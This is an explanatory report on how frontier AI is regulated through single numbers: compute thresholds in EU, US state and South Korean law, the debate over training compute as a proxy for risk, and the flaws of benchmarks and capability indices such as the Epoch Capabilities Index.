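# Single-number metrics for governing frontier AI: compute thresholds, benchmarks and capability indices

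## The numbers now used to decide which AI models are regulated

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as the large language models behind chatbots. One company trains such a model, and thousands of other businesses then use it for their own purposes. Since 2023, governments in Europe, the United States and South Korea have written rules specifically for these models, in addition to any rules for AI in hiring, medicine or lending. Legislators have mostly used a number to define which models are covered, because a list of names would go out of date within months and "the most capable models" is too vague for a developer who wants to know which duties will apply before spending money on a model.

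### Training compute, benchmark scores and capability indices

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large quantities. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of hardware. People often confuse the two, even in official documents, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article on the European rules. The figures in the laws are 10^25 and 10^26, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros, so the second is ten times the first. A good AI chip of the early 2020s could do about a quadrillion operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 and more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26,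 while ten thousand chips would reach 10^25 in under twelve days.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A typical one has a few hundred exam questions or programming problems with known answers, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. Unlike training compute, which describes what went into a model, a benchmark score describes something the model does, so nobody has the score until there is a model to test. The score applies only to that test and the conditions under which it was run, including how many attempts the testers allowed and what tools they supplied. A score of 80% on a chemistry exam is therefore not comparable to a score of 80% on a set of programming problems.

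A capability index is one number per model, calculated from its scores on many benchmarks. Indices are useful partly because a single test stops separating new models once they all get nearly everything right, and a harder test is no use for comparing them with the weak models of three years earlier. An index combines the tests into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. As with the consumer price index, which merges rent, bread and fuel into a single figure, somebody has to choose what to include and how much each item counts. The result has no natural unit, so a score of 150 is not a count of anything.

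### The thresholds in law

Training compute is the only one of these three numbers for which legislators have written a numerical threshold into law. The table lists the main instruments as of early October 2026 and includes the revoked American order for historical reference.

| Instrument | Number | Further condition | Duty that follows | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP | None for the presumption; the Commission can also designate models by decision | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, incident reports | European Commission, by delegated act |
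| European Commission guidelines of July 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | The model must be able to do a general range of tasks | Technical documentation, copyright compliance | European Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | State legislature; a state department recommends updates |
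| New York RAISE Act, as amended (effective 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full set of duties | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, registration | State legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (effective 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, plus registration and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | State legislature; a state agency recommends updates |
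| South Korea, AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree (in force) | At least 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology, and potential for widespread, significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights | Risk management over the system's whole life, incident response | The government, by amending the decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce, while the order stood |

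The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The second is that the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The 10^25 figure is only a presumption. If a model's training compute exceeds it, the law assumes the model has high-impact capabilities until someone shows otherwise. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is far below 10^25.

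The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a second, lower threshold. The Commission issued them partly in response to companies that complained about the burden of the Act and wanted more clarity, as reported in Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A model counts as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP if it can perform a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather or transcribes speech is excluded, however much compute went into it. Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the provider must provide documentation and respect copyright. Above 10^25, it must also assess risks, carry out red-teaming (attempts by testers to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model), meet security requirements and report incidents to the Commission. Digital Magazin describes this step as a change of regime, which seems right because the extra duties all apply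 once a model crosses the threshold, rather than increasing gradually with compute.

The three American state laws are similar. California's came first and served as the model for Illinois's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions and thresholds in the Illinois law closely track those of the other two states. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

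The newest of the three, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it, report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion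 in damage, by one of a few listed routes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

The heavier duties depend on a second number, the developer's revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also file a disclosure statement, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, report regularly on the risks of models it uses in-house and, from 2028, publish a safety framework and pay for the yearly audit. Only these large developers face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The revenue test presumably exists to spare small firms and universities the cost, but it means that two developers could train identical models and have quite different duties.

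The published framework must also state the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The state therefore sets the number that determines which developers must publish a framework, but leaves them to choose the finer measures they use to assess risk.

South Korea's rule, by contrast, applies only to systems that meet all three conditions listed in Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*: they must reach 10^26 operations, represent the state of the art, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Developers of these systems must run a risk management programme with quarterly updates and report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. (Eichen gives the threshold in operations "per second", which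 looks like the slip described above; Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as a cumulative total.) The Enforcement Decree sets the threshold. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* places the decree below the Act and above the ministry's notices and guidelines, so the government can change the number without a new Act.

Both the Act and the decree have applied since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has promised a year without fines. In late August, its notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft. BSA, the software industry's lobby, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026) to delay the notice until work on revising the Act was finished.

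The 10^26 figures trace back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers above the threshold to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of compute governance, lists the order as the one revoked regime, alongside the European threshold, which is still in force. Three state laws still use the order's figure, and the Korean decree has the same one.

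The tenfold difference between thresholds changes how Meta's openly released Llama 3 405B is regulated. The Austrian regulator RTR, cited by Digital Magazin, estimates that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the American and Korean one. The model therefore falls under the EU's strictest presumption but outside the frontier rules everywhere else in the table. Only a handful of models exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

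### Whether the European figure has moved

The official text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission could change it by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law without reopening the law itself. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

Pressure to use that power has been building for more than a year. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.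 The Digital Omnibus, the simplification package it proposed in November, left out the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the package "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold".

An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It listed the criteria for systemic risk as de-prioritised, though it was unclear whether that ruled them out for the year. If the account is accurate, the Commission planned to review the threshold before returning to the broader criteria.

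Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Omnibus became law on 27 July. It gave providers of high-risk AI systems more time but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has planned a review, but public reporting gives no sign of a proposed replacement figure.

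The American states have less room to adjust their numbers. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend updates in a yearly report, the first due by January 2029, but only the legislature can act on them. A developer planning a training run two years ahead may well prefer this, since a number that officials can change quickly may change during the run.

### Four jobs a number can do

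People who argue about these thresholds often have different uses in mind. A number can be used as a filter, to select models for further examination without judging how dangerous they are. It can trigger duties directly, so that a developer has obligations as soon as its model crosses the threshold. It can also be used to rank models or to track progress from year to year.

South Korea uses its compute threshold as a filter. A system that reaches 10^26 operations meets one of three criteria, and no safety duty applies until someone has also considered its technology and likely effects. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold triggers duties, though the heavier ones also depend on revenue. The revoked executive order also used it to trigger a reporting duty.

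The European figure of 10^25 serves two of the purposes. Legally it is a trigger, because the presumption imposes duties. But many of those duties consist of examining the model, by assessing its risks and trying to break it, so in practice the figure also selects models for a closer look. The 10^23 figure in the guidelines is used at an earlier step, to filter for models that are general-purpose at all. Ansari reads the academic literature as accepting compute thresholds in roughly this role, as a useful first screen that is not enough on its own to support a regulatory regime.

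None of these instruments ranks models. Illinois places the same obligations on a developer that trains a model with 10^27 operations as on one with the same revenue that uses just over 10^26. Benchmark tables and capability indices are used for ranking and for most tracking of progress. European law indirectly requires some tracking too, because the Commission can hardly keep a threshold in line with the state of the art unless somebody is following it. Article 51 also allows the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators that count as evidence of high-impact capabilities, so test scores, and perhaps one day an index, could carry more legal weight than they do now.

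The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A single figure for training compute serves as the trigger for all of these concerns. A number can be a trigger without measuring everything that matters, so using one does not imply that the law treats a threat to health and a threat to rights as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. A nursery may send home every child with a temperature above 38 degrees without believing that the thermometer measures a child's overall health or development. The harder question is whether regulators, companies and the public will come to read the numbers used for AI as the measure of a model's danger or worth, and what they would overlook if they did.

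## Training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk

Legislators want to know, before a model is trained, how much harm it could do. No instrument measures that, so training compute, which is easy to measure, serves as a proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out perhaps the fullest case for this proxy.

### The case for compute

The argument for using training compute as a stand-in for capability starts from scaling laws, which researchers found by training language models of many sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is its average error in these predictions. Scaling laws describe how loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at tasks people care about, such as writing code or answering exam questions, so more compute generally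 brings more capability.

More capable models have more potential to cause large-scale harm. Many abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a fault such as biased output affects more people.

The remaining premises are practical. A developer can easily calculate training compute, and can estimate it in advance because developers plan how long to run their chips before committing millions of dollars to them. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and a 10^26 run at about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip and excluding salaries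 and experiments. A threshold at either level therefore exempts most universities and small firms.

Measures more directly related to risk do worse on these practical points. Capability tests need a finished model, the number of users is unknown until release, and risk is even harder to estimate. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is currently the best measure for a first filter.

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. As an illustration, if each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk and say that capability tests and risk assessments, not compute, should determine which safety measures a developer must finally take. They accept precautions based on compute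 as long as the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute altogether, including rules on hiring software, copyright, privacy and liability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that a compute threshold should never define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

### Small models that beat large ones

The best-known criticism of the first premise is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer. Hooker points out that Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), does worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores from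 models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years.

These comparisons are about size, though, and the laws count operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the usual approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to pass one token through the model and the roughly four more needed to learn from the error. Training a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as training one with 176 billion if the developer uses 22 times as much text for the smaller model. Some of the small models that beat large ones may have had much more training for their size, which would not be evidence against a compute threshold.

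Hooker's explanations for the trend are harder to dismiss because they apply to the number of operations as well as to model size. Developers began removing duplicates and poor material from their training data, so models learned more from each operation. They also found better ways to refine a model after the main training run. New architectures (the arrangement of a model's parameters) can greatly change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did after 2017.

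Heim and Koessler claim that compute ranks models well when they share an architecture and training algorithm. Hooker's examples mostly compare newer models with older ones, so both can be right. But a fixed legal threshold applies the same figure to a model from 2023 and a model from 2026, so Hooker's objection holds against it.

She also objects that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Erben and colleagues largely concede both points in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study has four authors, including Heim, and does not represent the Commission's position. It finds that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for a single task, particularly when a model is refined after the main training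 run. Regulators tend to worry about single tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

### What one total adds together

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then refine it in post-training, for example so that it refuses dangerous requests or reasons better. When the EU drafted the AI Act, total training compute was in effect a measure of pre-training, which made up 90–99% of it according to an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google develops frontier models, so it has a stake in how they are governed.

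Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, appears to improve some capabilities substantially with little extra compute. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high, and assumes that o1-high is GPT-4o with reasoning training added. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

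OpenAI has not published the figures behind that guess. Since o1-high also takes longer on each answer, part of the gain does not come from training. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about its methods, so its evidence is firmer. Its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

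If these figures are even roughly right, a single compute total combines operations whose effects on capability differ widely by training stage, so the total alone is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI points out that raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the relation between compute and capability now depends on how a developer divides the compute between stages.

The split between pre-training and reasoning training is changing fast. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of the total, one tenfold increase brings it roughly level with pre-training. From then on it makes up a large share of the total and can grow no faster than the developer's budget. Total compute may then partly recover its value as a guide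 to which models are at the frontier. Epoch AI is less hopeful because, if reasoning training stays as productive at larger scales, a future model could fall well short of a threshold and still far exceed the capabilities that the threshold was meant to catch.

Some of the compute that contributes to a model's abilities is not counted in its total. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can keep much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Developers do this for commercial reasons, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count only the student's training. They also tend to leave out the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during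 post-training.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a request. A user or company can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer, having it produce several answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to a search engine or programming environment. None of these methods changes the training total, and Ansari found that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to them. Erben and colleagues think that is correct for a rule aimed at developers, since other people make these choices later. But one training total therefore corresponds to a range of capabilities, depending on who uses the model and how much they spend.

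Both sides in this dispute cite an estimate that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Hooker takes this as evidence that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler reply that legislators can allow for the effect when they set the threshold, and that evaluators should test the improved model rather than the raw one. The allowance would have to be large, since the European and American thresholds differ only tenfold.

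### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Even if developers had never changed the stages of training, better algorithms would have made it possible to train a more capable model with the same 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. It analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, usually rounded to three, with a confidence interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

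If a capability needs C operations now and efficiency improves r-fold a year, it will need C/r^t operations after t years. The table starts from a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The sixfold rate is slightly above the interval Ho and colleagues give, and is best treated as a high case.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | FLOP needed in 2026 | FLOP needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the interval) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
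| 3-fold (central estimate, rounded) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the interval) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold (high case) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

At the central rate, a developer in 2026 needs about a ninth of the compute to reproduce the capability that the EU threshold marked in 2024. Chips are also getting cheaper, by roughly 1.35-fold a year in the figures that Erben and colleagues use. Together, these trends would cut the cost of that capability from $7 million in 2024 to about $430,000 in 2026. Because the threshold is fixed, models that just reach it become more capable over time.

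These figures are less certain than they look in the table. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, up to 2023, so their rate excludes reasoning training and is little direct evidence of progress in hacking or biology. Using one yearly rate for models of every size may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more as the compute budget grows. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year in the same period, so some of the apparent progress over time may be an effect of scale. If so, smaller developers gain less than the average rate implies, and the drift below the threshold is slower than the table shows.

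As models below the threshold become more capable, more and more models also cross it. Forecasts of how many will do so are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year growing.

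Better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues would raise it to 10^26, because they want it to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and because a regulator can examine only a limited number. They would leave other rules to cover older capabilities that now take little compute. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, that growth would cancel out a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore also recommend regular reviews. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it adjusts automatically.

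The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold that rises with the frontier fits its wording. Illinois, however, defines catastrophic risk in deaths, injuries and dollars. A model that could contribute to 50 deaths remains just as dangerous when more capable models appear, unless society has become better at defending itself. Raising the threshold in such a law to keep the list of models short would exclude some for a reason unrelated to the harm the law describes.

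### From capability to harm

The second premise holds best for hazards that come from a model's capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. No user can get these things from a model that cannot do them, but a single malicious user may be enough to cause harm with one that can. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the time of GPT-4, argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models. This supports using compute as an early warning, but only until smaller models catch up.

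Training compute is only loosely related to risk. Heim and Koessler list other things that affect risk, including how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. They also note that more capable models may be more reliable, which would reduce the risk of accidents, but that nobody has the data to say whether this outweighs the risk that greater capability adds. Hooker gives a simpler example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, even though their risks differ greatly.

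It is hard to set a compute threshold even for a single hazard, such as biological risk. The US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. By mid-2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded that by a factor of six, but Hooker did not think that it, or the models close behind it, presented a clearly different risk from earlier ones.

Many other harms depend more on use than on capability. A hiring tool can discriminate whether its model took 10^22 operations to train or 10^26. Hooker observes that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised personal data, but these effects appear in models far below either legal threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, identifies bias as a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model, even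 one far from the frontier.

Heim and Koessler would answer that other rules should deal with these harms, and EU law has such rules for hiring, education and public services. The AI Act was originally built around the context in which people use a system, and the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) calls the one-dimensional thresholds for general-purpose models a significant departure from that approach. In a country with a frontier law and little else, the compute threshold does nothing about harms that arise from how people use a system. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that the threshold may even draw staff and money away from work on those harms. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the concern is reasonable given how few technical experts most governments employ.

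### Counting the operations and checking the count

The practical premises hold up better than the others, though not perfectly. There are two usual ways to calculate training compute, and Erben and colleagues compared them for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula above, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

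The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40% of peak speed, which is within the usual range, they would take about 67 days to reach the same total. In a set of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds.

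Deciding which operations to count is harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, because post-training then usually made up about 1% of the total and many companies repeat it on the same model. A year later, Heim and his new co-authors recommended counting everything that directly updates the final model's parameters. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They would exclude the compute used to generate text with another model if other developers could reuse that text, whereas a recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the count.

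Counting the compute used to generate training data can greatly increase a system's training total. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to produce each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Its total is therefore about 540 times larger if the self-play is included. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the moves were useful only for training that system. The same question now arises for language models, because reasoning training also has a model generate its own attempts and learn from them.

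A developer usually has a confident estimate of training compute in the last few weeks before the main training run. This timing doesn't apply to a company that updates one model continuously, because it has no distinct main run.

Outsiders can check a developer's declared compute only to a limited extent. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such records. Regulators can also compare a developer's two estimates with each other and with the energy the run consumed. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but a more efficient method could produce the same result. This check becomes less informative as the link between compute and capability weakens.

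### The filter defence

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds, including about what a threshold has to achieve. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support thresholds if governments implement them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

A filter can work well without measuring risk accurately, as long as it misses few dangerous models and its false alarms cause little trouble. Suppose a hundred new models appear in a year, five of them dangerous, and a threshold selects twenty, including all five. Fifteen of the twenty are false alarms, but the filter has worked very well because examiners will find every dangerous model and can ignore eighty harmless ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses contaminant concentrations in this way. A reading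 above a set level leads to a fuller assessment and does not in itself prove harm.

Much of the criticism is weaker when a compute threshold is only a first step that selects models for closer examination. Two models trained with equal compute can differ in risk, but this does not matter if both then go to an examiner who can tell them apart. It also matters little that the exact figure is arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds in general necessarily centre on what people can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the underlying risk. This limitation is acceptable in a first step if a better assessment follows.

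The defence fails if there are dangerous models among the eighty, because examining the other twenty, however carefully, will not find them. Distillation, cheaper training, productive reasoning methods and a threshold that rises with the frontier all make this more likely. Erben and colleagues answer that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first. The three American state laws define a frontier model by its compute and have no equivalent provision, so they will not cover a dangerous model below 10^26 until the legislature changes the law.

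A compute threshold also fails when false alarms are expensive. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, and that costly duties should depend on better evidence. Notifying a regulator is cheap, but the testing and security work that the EU presumption triggers is not. Imposing that work automatically was easier to justify when the threshold caught a few very rich companies. With 165 models above the threshold and the cost of crossing it falling every year, many false alarms would affect smaller firms, and the regulator might not have enough staff to examine the models selected.

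According to Erben and colleagues, the filter would fail completely if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with methods that use little compute. The most capable models would then no longer stand out by their training compute, and lowering the threshold would capture many ordinary models without reliably catching the dangerous ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, because training compute was still growing four- to fivefold a year. That growth is only indirect evidence, however. To find out whether the filter still worked, a regulator would have to test a sample of models below the threshold and see how many the filter should have caught.

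## How benchmark scores are combined into one capability number

Testing a finished model reveals more about what it can do than counting the operations used to train it. But a single benchmark can compare only models within a certain range of ability, as Epoch AI points out. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models all score close to the maximum, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

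A much harder test leaves room for progress but has the opposite problem, because it cannot distinguish between models that solve nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, for a score of 3%.

### Faulty questions

Even when scores fall in the useful range, the questions may be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and removed the flawed ones.

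Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that tests rejected correct fixes for not being written in one particular way. One fix had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem. Other tests checked for changes that were not in the problem description.

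About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. If all 82 are impossible to solve honestly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. Some models had also seen answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

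FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, leaving 338. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve, so checking is slow and expensive. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

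Errors like these may do little harm when researchers compare two models on the same test, since both models answer the same faulty questions. They matter more if a regulator sets a pass mark, because a model may then fall below it only because of the errors. Problems are not limited to these two benchmarks. The European Commission (2025) describes its researchers' review of about 110 studies that identify shortcomings in AI benchmarking.

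### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

An index covers a wider range of ability than a single benchmark and depends less on any one faulty test. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

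The index borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the expected score approaches but never reaches 100%.

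The remaining symbol, α, is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
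| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For a model with an ECI of 150, the ARC-AGI calculation is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, which gives a predicted score of σ(0.966), or about 72%. ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so it better separates models with capability close to 145, but it also saturates sooner. Between ECI 160 and 170, the predicted score rises from about 96% to 99% on ARC-AGI and from about 76% to 88% on WeirdML, so WeirdML is more useful for models that strong.

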